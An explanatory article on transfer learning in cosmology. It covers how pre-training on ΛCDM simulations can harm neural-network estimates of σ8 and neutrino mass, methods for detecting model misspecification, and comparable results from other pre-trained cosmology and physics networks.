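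Krishnaraj and colleagues tested their two summaries separately and did not try voids, halos or any combination. They expect transfer to be easier with galaxies or lensing. That would protect the estimate of σ8 but provide less information about Mν.

### More simulations and a fresh start

The most reliable remedy is more fine-tuning simulations, since Krishnaraj and colleagues report the harm only where these were few. The drawback is that pre-training is supposed to make those extra simulations unnecessary. In the workshop version, they do not say how many simulations the pre-trained network needed to catch up on σ8 and Mν.

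Choosing simulations carefully could reduce the number needed. Krouglova and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and ran new simulations at the parameter values where the networks disagreed most. This improved the results in one of three benchmark problems and made no significant difference in the other two. For neutrinos, an analyst might instead run pairs of simulations with the same σ8 and initial ripples but different values of Mν. The difference between the spectra in each pair would show the effect of neutrino mass with much of the random scatter removed.

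Averaging several fine-tuned networks is less promising. Saoulis and colleagues found that averaging nine networks made the error bars reliable with only 60 detailed simulations, but all nine started from the same pre-trained weights. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between such networks, but it would not remove an error they all inherited from pre-training.

Finally, an analyst can train a second network from scratch on the same simulations and compare the two for each parameter. This is how Krishnaraj and colleagues found the problem, which was not visible in the total error. The comparison needs no extra simulations if some are already set aside for validation, and the networks are small enough to train quickly. A simple fix, which they did not try, would be to use the pre-trained network for the parameters it measures better and the other network for σ8 and Mν. This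 works for single best estimates. It would be harder with full posteriors, because two separate networks do not describe how uncertainties on different parameters, such as σ8 and h, depend on each other.

The comparison is only as good as the validation set. If a network's errors follow a bell curve, the uncertainty on its mean squared error, as a fraction of the value, is about

√(2/N),

where N is the number of validation universes. That is 8% for the 300 universes in the study and 20% for 50. Testing both networks on the same universes helps, because they tend to find the same ones difficult. Even so, someone with only a few dozen simulations to spare could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy, and that is when negative transfer is most likely.

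## Did the study show that AI misses new physics, and how could unexpected physics be detected?

The study did not show that AI misses new physics in the sense that several news reports suggested. Krishnaraj and colleagues measured how accurately networks estimate known parameters in simulated universes, but did not test whether a network could flag an unfamiliar universe as unusual. Detecting an effect that nobody has simulated is a different task, and other physicists are developing methods for it.

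### What the press reported

TechNews asked in its headline, *AI 快速學會宇宙法則，反而看不見新物理現象？* (2026), whether an AI that quickly learns the laws of the universe becomes unable to see new physical phenomena. InternetUA went furthest, reporting in *Штучний інтелект прискорює пошук нових законів Всесвіту* (2026) that neural networks literally lose the ability to notice completely new laws of physics. Gizmodo wrote that the network relied on what it already knew, "causing it to miss potential clues" to physics beyond the standard model. Tech Times wrote that pre-trained networks "misclassify neutrino mass as a known clustering parameter", although the networks estimate numbers rather than classify. The News International's *Scientists say AI can find new Physics faster but not without risks* (2026) was more restrained.

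Some of the confusion comes from the paper's own wording. Krishnaraj and colleagues write in the abstract that pre-training "may also hinder learning new physics", and in the conclusions that it may "bias representations in ways that hinder the discovery of new physics". "Learning new physics" here means learning from labelled examples to measure a parameter such as Mν, but a reader who doesn't know this will probably take it to mean noticing something unknown. Bayer described the experiment more accurately to Gizmodo, saying that the network struggled when new physics "overlaps with directions it has already learned".

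Nor were the pre-trained networks blind to neutrino mass. In one test they measured it less accurately than networks trained from scratch.

The headline could still be right in some cases. Suppose an astronomer analyses real data with a network trained only on ΛCDM, and the universe contains an effect that changes the data much as a different σ8 would. The network would return a slightly wrong σ8, such as 0.78 instead of 0.80, and nobody would be alarmed because the result would look like an ordinary ΛCDM measurement.

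A traditional fit that assumes ΛCDM would absorb the effect in the same way, so neither transfer learning nor AI is the cause of this problem. In *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of model misspecification in physics, Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes with any physical modelling. They add that machine learning can make it worse, because networks pick up subtle defects in simulations, but can also make it easier to detect.

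Negative transfer could also delay the discovery of an effect that astronomers are already looking for, such as neutrino mass, by making measurements less sensitive. For example, if the typical error on Mν rose from 0.20 to 0.25 eV, the smallest mass at least three times the error would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 eV. A real mass between those values would no longer stand out.

### Three different tasks

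Breitman (2026), in *When precise inference is wrong*, distinguishes three things an analyst can do with a model and some data.

| Task | Question | What the analyst needs | In the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimation | If this model is right, which parameter values fit the data? | One model | Yes, in every test |
| Model selection | Which of these models explains the data better? | Two or more models | No |
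| Model criticism | Does this model describe the data adequately? | One model, and knowledge of how much its data normally vary | No |

Model selection uses a quantity called the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the data x under a model M, averaged over all the parameter values θ that the model allows:

p(x | M) = ∫ p(x | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

The ratio of two models' evidences shows which one the data favour, but not whether that model is adequate. If an analyst compares two versions of ΛCDM, one with massless neutrinos and one with massive neutrinos, the ratio will favour one of them even if the real cause of a discrepancy is modified gravity.

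Most of the current hints against ΛCDM come from the first two tasks. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma, 2025) points out that cosmologists have found anomalies either by comparing parameter values from different eras of cosmic history or by fitting a specific extension, such as dark energy described by w₀ and wₐ. Fitting an extension can only find one that someone has already thought of. Of the tasks, model criticism comes closest to detecting unexpected physics.

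### Why a ΛCDM network always gives a ΛCDM answer

The outputs of a network pre-trained on ΛCDM always lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst converts each one back into a parameter value:

σ8 = 0.60 + 0.40 × output.

The network returns a σ8 between 0.60 and 1.00, along with values for the other four parameters, for any 79 numbers it is given, whether they are the power spectrum of a universe with modified gravity or just random numbers. It has no output to indicate that none of these values fits the input.

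A network that gives a full posterior, with error bars, has the same limitation. Bayes' theorem divides by the evidence so that the probabilities add up to 1, and this removes the information about how well the model fits overall. For example, suppose σ8 could take only two values, equally likely beforehand. If the data have a probability of 0.9 under the first value and 0.0009 under the second, the posterior gives the first value a probability of 99.9%. If both probabilities of the data were a hundred billion times smaller, neither value would explain the data, but the posterior would be the same.

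The toy example from the earlier sections shows how a precise answer can be wrong. With clumping s = 0.80 and neutrino mass m = 0.20, the small-scale measurement x₁ is 0.70 and the large-scale measurement x₂ is 0.80, each with a typical error of 0.02. An analyst who assumes massless neutrinos treats both as measurements of s and averages them. The result, 0.75 ± 0.014, is more precise than either measurement alone, but it is below the true value of 0.80 by 3.5 times its stated error.

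If x₂ is five times noisier, with an error of 0.10, the analyst gives it little weight and gets 0.704 ± 0.020, which is almost five error bars from the true value. The analyst is also less likely to notice the problem, because the gap between 0.70 and 0.80 is no larger than the error on x₂.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues define model misspecification strictly, so even a model that produces the right data through the wrong mechanism counts as misspecified. They acknowledge that no test on the data could expose such a model. Tests can, however, detect when the data don't match anything the model can produce.

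They describe three kinds of test. Goodness-of-fit tests check whether the data look like the model's output. Data splitting checks whether different parts of the data agree. Closure tests check whether a method recovers the right answer from simulated data with known parameters. Krishnaraj and colleagues' tests on unseen simulations are closure tests, which cannot reveal that the simulations leave out something real.

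### Learning which data are improbable

In the toy example, the measurements x₁ and x₂ agree, apart from noise, in every universe with massless neutrinos, so those universes lie close to a diagonal line on a graph of x₂ against x₁. The point (0.70, 0.80) lies off that line, so a program that had learned where massless universes fall could flag it without any information about neutrinos.

With many measurements nobody can draw the graph, but a network can learn its equivalent. A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation f from complicated data x to a simple bell curve z. The program can calculate how much f stretches or squeezes the space around each point, which gives the probability density of the original data:

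p(x) = p(z) × |det(∂z/∂x)|, with z = f(x).

The determinant is the stretching factor. Data unlike anything in the training set should get a low density.

Akhmetzhanova and colleagues apply this to maps of matter in four steps:

1. Compress. A network reduces each map of 256 × 256 pixels to 40 numbers. They train it to keep as much information as possible about six parameters: Ωm, σ8 and four that control how exploding stars and black holes stir up gas.
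2. Learn the density. A normalizing flow learns how those 40 numbers are distributed over all the simulated universes. Since the simulations cover the whole range of parameters, this density is an estimate of the evidence. A very low value suggests that no setting of the parameters explains the map well.
3. Blur. They repeat the calculation with the maps blurred by different amounts, to find out at which scales the model fails. Both networks handle every level of blurring, so no retraining is necessary.
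4. Rank. They compare the density of each test map with the densities of normal maps and record its percentile.

Akhmetzhanova and colleagues ran a test with CAMELS, a collection of simulations that follow gas and galaxies as well as dark matter. The simulations come from several research groups' programs, which differ in how they treat processes too small to simulate directly. The researchers trained their networks on 900 simulations from one program, Astrid, then treated simulations from two others, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, as if they were the real universe. For testing, they used 27 simulations from each program, with 15 maps from each simulation. These simulations had the same nominal parameters but different initial ripples.

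If a program's maps were indistinguishable from Astrid's, their average percentile would be 50. For maps of all matter, SIMBA's average fell from above 50 with heavy blurring to about 20 when the smallest details were visible, while IllustrisTNG's stayed near 45. For maps of gas, both fell below 20 at small scales. A single map at the 20th percentile wouldn't be unusual, but an average of 20 over 27 independent universes is, because chance would typically move that average by only about 6 points. In a real survey, astronomers could similarly average over many maps by dividing the observed volume into smaller ones.

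The anomaly check generally flagged data where the parameter estimates were unreliable. As the percentiles fell towards small scales, the error bars on Ωm and σ8 became less trustworthy. But how anomalous the data looked was a poor guide to how unreliable the estimates were. In the gas maps, IllustrisTNG looked less anomalous than SIMBA but produced considerably more biased estimates.

### Whole maps or summaries?

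Diao, Dai and Seljak (2025), in *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps*, skip the compression and learn the density of the map itself. Their maps show gravitational lensing. A continuous-time flow changes a map gradually, in 1,000 small steps here, until it has become pure random noise with a known probability density. The program adds up the stretching along the way:

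log p(map) = log p(noise) + ∫ (rate of stretching) dt.

They trained the flows on maps made from 80 simulations that contained only dark matter. They created the anomaly by adding the effects of ordinary gas and stars on halos afterwards. They then compared 304 normal maps with 1,024 altered ones. Each method's score was the chance that it gives a random normal map a higher probability density than a random altered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

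The table gives the scores at two noise levels, set by how many galaxies a telescope can measure per square arcminute of sky. The target for the Euclid telescope and the Rubin Observatory's survey is roughly 30. The last column estimates how many altered maps each method would catch at the higher noise level if 5% of normal maps set off a false alarm. This estimate assumes the log densities follow bell curves of equal width.

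| Method | Score, 30 galaxies | Score, 100 galaxies | Altered maps caught, 30 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map, flow matching | 0.87 | 0.95 | 48% |
| Whole map, diffusion model | 0.85 | 0.94 | 43% |
| 112 standard texture measures | 0.73 | 0.81 | 22% |
| 128 features from a network trained to measure parameters | 0.54 | 0.60 | 7% |

Flow matching and diffusion are two ways of training a continuous-time flow. Each map covers only about 12 square degrees of sky. When Diao and colleagues combined five maps, flow matching identified every altered case.

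These scores are upper limits, because the test assumes that the analyst already knows Ωm and σ8. Uncertainty about them would widen the range of data that count as normal. The flow-matching score also fell to 0.79 in a universe with weaker clumping, probably because noise hid more of the small-scale signal.

An unusually *high* density can also be a warning. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that would suspect a different coin. In a separate test, Diao and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how far a map's density was from the typical value in either direction. With this measure, they picked the right noise level out of three for all 304 maps.

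The bottom row of the table matters most for pre-trained networks. Like the frozen design in the neutrino test, a network trained to measure cosmological parameters may discard the signs of an unfamiliar effect. Diao and colleagues caution that the effect can still influence such a network even when the network's features don't reveal it. Part of the effect can look like a change in a parameter and bias the estimate.

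Akhmetzhanova and colleagues also used features from a network trained to measure parameters, and theirs did detect differences, probably because it had to learn four parameters that describe the behaviour of gas and so kept the details in which the three programs differ. They chose compression because an anomaly in the raw data may have nothing to do with the parameters of interest. That makes sense for protecting a measurement of σ8, but someone looking for new physics would also want to know about an effect that does not affect σ8.

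A network pre-trained to recover five ΛCDM parameters is more like the one in the bottom row, so its internal features would probably be poor at revealing unexpected physics. Searching the 79 numbers of the power spectrum would work better.

Neither group tested its method on massive neutrinos or modified gravity. The scales also differ, because a CAMELS box is 25/h megaparsecs on a side and about half of the 79 bins in the neutrino test cover waves too long to fit inside it.

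### Checking whether parts of the data agree

Breitman uses data splitting, which doesn't require estimating the density of whole maps. The work covers the cosmic dawn, when the first stars formed, and the reionisation that followed, when starlight stripped electrons from the hydrogen between galaxies. Radio telescopes look for this hydrogen through its emission at a wavelength of 21 centimetres.

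The method takes one model and fits it to part A of the data, to part B, and to both together. A statistic called the suspiciousness then compares the fits:

log S = ⟨log L_AB⟩ − ⟨log L_A⟩ − ⟨log L_B⟩.

L is the probability of the data for given parameter values, and the angle brackets mean an average over the posterior from that fit. Log S is close to zero, apart from random scatter, if one set of parameters fits both parts well, and strongly negative if no single set does.

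In the toy example with equal errors of 0.02, log S is −5.75, which corresponds to a disagreement of about 3.5σ. Even an analyst who did not know about neutrino mass would see that something was wrong. With the noisier x₂, log S is 0.02, so the test shows no disagreement, even though the estimate of s is further from the truth.

In Breitman's main experiment, a wrong model fit the data well. The data were a simulated observation by the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, of a universe with two populations of early galaxies. Breitman fitted them once with the model that had generated them and once with a simpler model that lacks the smaller galaxies. The simpler model matched the measured 21-centimetre power spectrum. When Breitman added random noise in 50 different ways, a standard goodness-of-fit test rejected the simpler model in only 15 cases. But to make up for the missing galaxies,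 the fit overestimated the X-ray output of the remaining ones, for a given rate of star formation, at ten times the true value.

Splitting the power spectrum at redshift 10 exposed the problem with the simpler model, which gave log S = −7.45, compared with 0.80 for the correct model. The usual formula for converting log S to a significance did not apply, so Breitman calibrated the result against 150 noisy simulations analysed with the correct model. None showed as strong a disagreement, so the significance is at least 2.7σ. Extrapolating from the simulations gives about 3.4σ. Model selection would have rejected the simpler model more decisively, with an evidence ratio of over a million to one, but only because the correct model was available for comparison.

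Breitman also tried the method on real observations. Under a galaxy model designed before Webb's launch, the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes' counts of galaxies by brightness at redshifts below 10 disagreed at 5.0σ with those above 10. The model was known to have trouble with Webb's bright early galaxies, so the result was more a test of the method than a discovery. Doubling the uncertainties on the more distant galaxies reduced the disagreement to 2.1σ. Upper limits from HERA, a radio telescope in South Africa, showed no conflict, as Breitman expected, since two sets of data that only rule out strong signals can hardly contradict each other.

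The choice of split matters, because only two of the four ways to divide the simulated observation showed that the simpler model was inadequate. An analyst who tries many splits must also allow for the chance that one looks significant by luck. Each test requires three or four separate fits. Breitman ran them on a laptop in a few to tens of minutes each, because a trained network replaced the full simulation.

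### When there is nothing to flag

All these methods fail if the new effect is fully degenerate with a known parameter. Change the toy example so that neutrinos lower both measurements equally:

x₁ = s − 0.5m and x₂ = s − 0.5m.

A universe with s = 0.80 and m = 0.20 now gives (0.70, 0.70), exactly as a universe with s = 0.70 and massless neutrinos does. The point lies on the diagonal line, so its density is normal. The two measurements agree, so splitting the data reveals nothing. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues explain this limit with the same kind of case, in which gas physics imitates a change in σ8, and stress that no method of detecting unfamiliar data can avoid it.

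Neutrino mass and σ8 are not fully degenerate, so a detector could use some of the neutrino signal, but only the part that no combination of ΛCDM parameters can imitate. The wide parameter ranges in the ΛCDM simulations make that part smaller, because a small shift in σ8 stays well inside the range from 0.60 to 1.00.

Adding another kind of data can solve this problem. In the changed toy example, a third measurement that depends on s but not on m would give 0.80, while the other two give 0.70. Cosmologists do something similar when they fit ΛCDM to the microwave background, use the fit to predict how matter should clump today, and compare the prediction with surveys. A σ8 of 0.78 looks ordinary by itself, but it is worth investigating if the microwave background fit predicts 0.80 and both errors are small enough.

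### When the alarm goes off

An alarm shows that the data and the model disagree, but it rarely shows why. The cause may be new physics, a crude approximation in the simulation, a fault in the instrument or a badly trained network. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall two famous false discoveries. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light because of faulty timing equipment. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, which later work attributed to dust in our galaxy.

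In tests, both flow methods detected differences in the treatment of gas and stars, which no current simulation gets exactly right. A sensitive detector applied to a real survey would therefore probably flag imperfect modeling of galaxy formation long before it flagged a new law of physics. Even the Quijote simulations could produce a misleading alarm, because a detector trained on the ΛCDM runs might respond partly to the neutrino runs' different starting formula.

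The scale at which the mismatch appears can help distinguish new physics from the effects of gas. Gas physics matters mostly on small scales, so a mismatch found only there is weak evidence for new physics. A mismatch on large scales, where gravity dominates, is harder to explain by gas. This distinction is less useful for neutrinos, which also act on small scales.

Physicists often respond to a mismatch by making the model more flexible. In *Many Wrongs Make a Right*, Alvarez, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) blend several inaccurate simulations of particle collisions in proportions fitted to the data. In a simulated search for pairs of Higgs bosons, this gave reliable estimates of how many collisions contained the signal. The method suits searches like this one, where physicists know what they are looking for. A cosmologist who used a similar blend to account for uncertainty about gas might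 also absorb an unknown effect. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide the signals physicists hope to find, and they advise testing any plausible physical explanation before correcting for the mismatch.

Finding the cause of a discrepancy can take years. The expansion rate that ΛCDM predicts from the microwave background disagrees with direct measurements based on supernovae and other distance indicators. Cosmologists have long known about this discrepancy, the Hubble tension, but still disagree on whether it reflects new physics or an error in one of the measurements.

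## Do other pre-trained cosmology models show the same weakness?

Most other pre-trained cosmology networks have not shown the weakness that Krishnaraj and colleagues found, but most were not tested in a way that could reveal it. In the neutrino test, fine-tuning added a new parameter, Mν, whose effects resemble those of a familiar one, σ8, and the network had to estimate both. The projects below change the simulator, the data or the field of physics between pre-training and fine-tuning, but none adds a new parameter with effects similar to those of a familiar one. Several did find that pre-training can hurt performance, though for other reasons.

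### From approximate gravity to gas and stars

The closest comparison is the follow-up that Yamamoto and Bayer released in October 2026. They pre-trained networks on FastPM, a program that computes gravity on a grid in a few time steps, and then fine-tuned them on CAMELS, the small, detailed simulations used in the anomaly-detection tests. The networks estimate a full posterior for Ωm and σ8 from the ordinary power spectrum.

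A FastPM run with 20 time steps takes about one processor-hour. A CAMELS run takes 250 with gravity alone and 3,000 with gas, stars and black holes. The table shows what pre-training saved for three kinds of target data, compared with training on CAMELS alone. The "cheapest" pre-training set has 2,000 runs of 20 steps. The larger sets have 10,000 runs of either 20 or 200 steps.

| Target power spectrum | CAMELS runs needed, cheapest set | CAMELS runs needed, larger sets | Total computing time saved, cheapest set |
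|---|---|---|---|
| All matter, gravity only | about 10% | as few as 5% | 8.8 times |
| Dark matter, in runs with gas | 15% | as few as 7% | 6.8 times |
| All matter, in runs with gas | about 20% | as few as 15% | 4.7 times |

The last column includes the pre-training runs, which the "factor of ten" in the neutrino study left out. Pre-training can still save computation overall because each pre-training run needs so much less of it than the simulations it helps replace. By the break-even condition given earlier, m × r × Δn > N, the 2,000 pre-training runs make up for the computation they use once they save about eight gravity-only runs (r = 250) or one run with gas (r = 3,000).

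The savings leave out the 100 CAMELS runs kept for validation. Training on gravity-only runs alone took about 70,000 processor-hours, or 280 runs. Counting 100 validation runs on both sides of the comparison would reduce the saving in that test from a factor of 8.8 to about 3.

Yamamoto and Bayer measured the savings at a fixed score. The score is the average of

−log q(true parameters | data),

where q is the probability density that the network assigns. Lower is better. They rescaled both parameters to run from −1 to 1, so a network that ignored the data and spread its probability evenly would score log 4, or about 1.39. The target score was 1, which corresponds to about 1.5 times as much density at the true values. That is a loose measurement, as one would expect from such small boxes.

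With 400 or more CAMELS runs, the baseline and the networks pre-trained on 20-step runs both levelled off at a score of about 0.7. Pre-training on 10,000 of the more accurate 200-step runs lowered the score to 0.5 for the gravity-only data and 0.6 for the other two datasets, better than the baseline achieved with any number of CAMELS runs. But those 10,000 runs took 95,000 processor-hours, more than the baseline needed to reach the target in the gravity-only test.

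Pre-training did not make the error bars less trustworthy. With only 10 or 25 CAMELS runs, both kinds of network were somewhat overconfident (the true values fell outside the stated ranges too often), though the pre-trained ones were generally less so. With 50 or more runs, both were well calibrated.

### Why did σ8 not suffer?

Exploding stars and black holes push gas out of dense regions, which lowers small-scale power much as a smaller σ8 would. FastPM contains no gas, so a network pre-trained on it should learn a rule for σ8 that gives wrong values when gas is present. Yamamoto and Bayer mention this risk and cite the neutrino study, but report no negative transfer. They don't say why, so the following explanations are only possibilities.

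Yamamoto and Bayer may have found no harm because they used the ordinary power spectrum. Pre-training did no harm with that statistic in the neutrino study either. But the neutrino study stopped at k = 0.5 h per megaparsec, while Yamamoto and Bayer went to much smaller scales, up to k = 5, where gas matters far more.

The task was also easier in one respect, because the network never estimates the four settings that control the strength of stellar and black-hole feedback, which vary from one CAMELS run to the next. It only has to learn that small-scale power has become a less reliable guide to σ8, and no new output sends corrections back through the shared layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the toy example the old rule worsened the estimate of clumping even though the neutrino mass wasn't being estimated.

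Chance variation may have hidden the problem. A CAMELS box has 1/64,000 of the volume of a box in the neutrino study, so its power spectrum has much more random variation. A rule for σ8 learned from such boxes is already imprecise, and an error caused by gas could be small by comparison.

The score covers Ωm and σ8 jointly, so a better estimate of one could also have hidden a worse estimate of the other. In the neutrino study, the total error fell while the errors on σ8 and Mν rose. This can happen in fewer ways with two parameters than with six, but only separate errors for σ8 would rule it out.

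The missing gas physics may have reduced the saving, which was largest for gravity-only data, smaller for dark matter in the runs with gas, and smallest for all matter, where gas contributes directly. Yamamoto and Bayer attribute this pattern to how much of the relevant physics FastPM contains. The saving shrank as the mismatch grew, but it never became a loss.

The 20-step runs show that a mismatch can be harmless. They have too little power on every scale, which by itself looks like a low σ8, but pre-training on them still helped. For given values of Ωm and σ8, the shortfall is about the same, so fine-tuning only has to recalibrate the rule learned in pre-training. Neutrino mass, however, varies from universe to universe, so no fixed correction can remove its effect.

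Two earlier papers each cover half of the step from FastPM simulations to simulations with gas. In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, Saoulis, Piras and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a network on gravity-only CAMELS runs and fine-tuned it on runs with gas, using maps of the dark matter instead of power spectra. Pre-training cut the number of detailed simulations needed by a factor of 8 to 15. In the harder of two tests, the network estimated five cosmological parameters while 23 settings for gas, stars and black holes also varied. Again, it did not have to estimate any of the new effects, and the maps showed only dark matter, which gas affects indirectly.

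Thiele, Bayer and Takeishi (2025), in *Simulation-Efficient Cosmological Inference with Multi-Fidelity SBI*, pre-trained on approximate FastPM simulations and then trained on the more detailed Quijote simulations. They used the same 79-number power spectrum and the same five ΛCDM parameters as the neutrino study's pre-training. Besides plain fine-tuning, they tried a method that keeps using the approximate simulations in the second stage and adds two terms to the training error. The first trains a small network to translate features of an approximate simulation into those of a detailed one. The second penalizes differences between the new network's output and the pre-trained network's output on the translated data. With 10,000 approximate simulations and between 100 and 1,000 detailed ones, this method did moderately better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few detailed simulations.

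Krishnaraj and colleagues suggest that such a method might improve their results too, but it might also make the neutrino problem worse. The method's derivation assumes that both simulators have the same parameters, and rewarding agreement with a network trained only on massless neutrinos could preserve the learned rule that needs to change.

### Error bars that stay too narrow

The 2026 lensing study by Saoulis and colleagues is the work that most resembles a real survey. Its mock observations imitate KiDS-Legacy, a lensing data set from the Kilo-Degree Survey, and include the survey's irregular outline on the sky, the random shapes of galaxies, errors in the estimated distances, and the tendency of neighbouring galaxies to line up. The researchers pre-trained on about 100,000 mocks made from quick random maps, then fine-tuned on mocks made from as few as 60 detailed, gravity-only simulations.

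Pre-training caused a different fault here. The quick maps lead to slightly tighter limits on the parameters than the detailed simulations justify, and a network fine-tuned on only a few detailed simulations still produced limits that were too tight. Saoulis and colleagues estimate that removing this bias took about 100 detailed simulations, or 60 when they averaged nine networks. A single network fine-tuned on 150 simulations was still off by about a fifth of an error bar, an error that cosmologists have accepted in earlier work.

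In both cases, the models carried over something that was true in pre-training to a setting where it was false. Here, though, the error bars had the wrong width. The neutrino study could not have shown this problem because its networks don't produce error bars.

Saoulis and colleagues did not add parameters between the two stages. They list this as a practical problem for future work, such as when an analyst wants to include gas physics after pre-training, and mention that others have tried dummy outputs. They also warn that transfer may become less useful as surveys improve. The KiDS maps are so noisy that the two kinds of simulation look the same by eye. With less noise, their differences would be clearer in the data and affect the results more. The neutrino study fits this, since the harm appeared only with the more sensitive of its two summaries.

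Saoulis and colleagues recommend testing whether physics that the simulations leave out entirely biases the results, as other lensing teams have done. Those teams found that networks were fairly robust to missing gas physics and similar effects at the precision of current surveys. Saoulis and colleagues also suggest training several networks and treating disagreement among them as a warning, though networks fine-tuned from the same weights could share a mistake.

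### A network trained on particle collisions

If pre-training on ΛCDM ties a network too closely to σ8, pre-training on something unrelated might avoid the problem. Mikuni, Elsharkawy and Nachman (2025) tried an extreme case in *Omnicosmos* by adapting OmniLearned, a network trained on one billion jets, to cosmology. Jets are the narrow sprays of particles that emerge from high-energy collisions. A jet and a simulated universe can both be described as an unordered set of points. For each universe, the researchers used the heaviest halos as points, up to 5,000 of them. They had to replace only 0.09% of the network's weights.

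They scored the estimates of Ωm and σ8 by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the mean. In one set of simulations, called CAMELS-SAM, with 600 universes for training, the results were:

| Network | R² for Ωm | R² for σ8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pre-trained on jets, all weights fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Pre-trained on jets, main layers frozen | 0.89 | 0.91 |
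| Pre-trained on random points, main layers frozen | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The last row is a control in which Mikuni and colleagues pre-trained the same architecture on ten million clouds of points drawn from bell curves, to check that the benefit came from the jets and not from pre-training on just any data. Krzmanc, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) found similar results in another field. In *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models*, they report that pre-training on jets helped with data from a neutrino detector, while pre-training on text barely helped.

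On Quijote halos with 100 training universes, the control network, which was pre-trained on random points, could not estimate σ8. It returned roughly the average value every time, whatever settings Mikuni and colleagues tried. A network trained from scratch did better, so this was negative transfer. It happened because the frozen layers had learned nothing useful about clustering, whereas the network in the neutrino study had learned a rule for σ8 that was too specific.

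Freezing the jet-trained layers did not hurt performance, whereas the frozen design was the worst of the three in the neutrino study. One possible reason is that the jet network never learned to estimate σ8, so its training did not favor discarding other information. But the frozen neutrino network also had to compress each power spectrum into 10 numbers, and Mikuni and colleagues estimated only Ωm and σ8, with no new effect that could be confused with either. The advantage of pre-training also shrank when data were plentiful. With all 19,651 Quijote training universes, R² for σ8 was 0.871 with jet pre-training and 0.868 with training from scratch.

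### Would pre-training without labels help?

OmniLearned's training included labels, such as the type of each jet. SKATR, a network for radio maps of hydrogen in the early universe, around the time of reionisation, was trained without labels. Pietschke, Heneka and colleagues tested whether SKATR could transfer from one simulator to another in *Cross-simulator transfer with foundation model summaries* (August 2026).

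SKATR is trained to predict a numerical description of the hidden part of a map from the visible part, without being given the parameters that produced the map. The researchers trained it on 67,325 maps from a fast, approximate program, froze it, and used it to reduce each map from a much slower program to 360 numbers. They then trained a small new network to estimate five properties of the early galaxies from those numbers.

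The researchers also ran the control most relevant to the neutrino result. They trained a network with the same architecture on the same approximate maps, but with labels, so that it learned to estimate the parameters behind each map. They trained a third network only on maps from the slower program. The table gives R², averaged over the five properties, for 500 and for 6,517 labelled maps from the slower program. "Noise" means the researchers added the noise expected from the Square Kilometre Array and removed the parts of the signal that other radio sources would swamp.

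| First stage of training | 500 maps | 6,517 maps | 500 maps, noise | 6,517 maps, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate maps without labels, then frozen | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Approximate maps with labels, then frozen | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Slower program's maps only | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

Pre-training with labels helped when there were few maps and they were clean. On noisy maps, it did worse than no pre-training, whichever of the two numbers of examples was used. Pre-training without labels did best in every case, even though neither of the frozen pre-trained networks had been trained on noisy maps and the network without pre-training had. The network pre-trained without labels also gave the most reliable error bars.

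So training with labels can make a network rely on details that don't carry over, at least in this case. Pietschke and colleagues suggest that estimating parameters rewards a network for using any quirk of the simulator that helps, while filling gaps rewards it for learning how different parts of the signal relate. They call this a working hypothesis because they have not yet examined what the 360 numbers represent.

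The experiment provides no direct evidence about σ8, which had the same value in every simulation. The two stages differed in simulator, galaxy parameters and noise, and none of these changes was a new effect chosen because it looks like an old one. The comparison also favoured SKATR somewhat, since the researchers did not tune the other networks separately. When they gave the third network rotated and reflected copies of its training maps, it came close to SKATR's accuracy with all 6,517 clean maps, but not with only a few.

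Removing labels may not be enough to fix the weakness. In the toy example, the small-scale measurement x₁ and the large-scale measurement x₂ are equal in every universe with massless neutrinos, apart from noise in x₂. A network can learn this without labels by predicting one measurement from the other. Because the difference between them is unpredictable in these universes, the network may drop it from its summary, even though that difference is what reveals neutrino mass. Label-free training would remove the pressure to turn small-scale power into an estimate of σ8, but the network would still learn only from universes without the new effect.

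### What the neutrino study left untested

In the workshop version, Krishnaraj and colleagues propose trying full posteriors, galaxy clustering and gravitational lensing next, and suggest that similar tests could be useful in particle physics. The team also wants to run the more realistic tests that Bayer described to Gizmodo and find out which questions in cosmology benefit most from transfer learning.

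When σ8 and Mν are hard to separate, a full posterior should show a long, thin range of possible combinations, which a single estimate cannot show. A network pre-trained on massless neutrinos starts with a range that is far too short. In the toy example with an error of 0.02 on x₁ and 0.10 on x₂, the uncertainty on clumping is 0.02 when neutrinos have no mass and about 0.10 when the mass can take any value from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning would therefore have to widen the error bars fivefold as well as correct the estimate. Krishnaraj and colleagues expect broadly similar conclusions for networks that predict posteriors, but the overconfidence in the lensing study suggests that calibration would need to be checked separately.

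Galaxies would bring a new degeneracy. They cluster more or less strongly than matter does, by a factor b that cosmologists call the bias. On large scales,

galaxy power ≈ b² × matter power,

and the matter power is proportional to σ8². The height of the curve therefore gives only the product of b and σ8. A network pre-trained on matter would have learned to read σ8 from the height and would have to stop doing so. Pre-training on simulated galaxies with varying bias could avoid this. The lower sensitivity of galaxies to neutrino mass, which should make transfer easier, does not help with the bias.

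Masks and noise could either reduce or increase the harm from pre-training. A survey covers an irregular region with gaps, which mixes neighbouring wavelengths in the power spectrum and makes the local density near an edge hard to measure. Poor density measurements are a problem for the marked power spectrum, which depends on local density everywhere. Noise would hide some of the neutrino signal and perhaps some of the harm, but in the SKATR experiment noise made pre-training with labels harmful instead of helpful. Saoulis and colleagues avoided a mismatch between the two training stages by applying the same mask and noise model in both.

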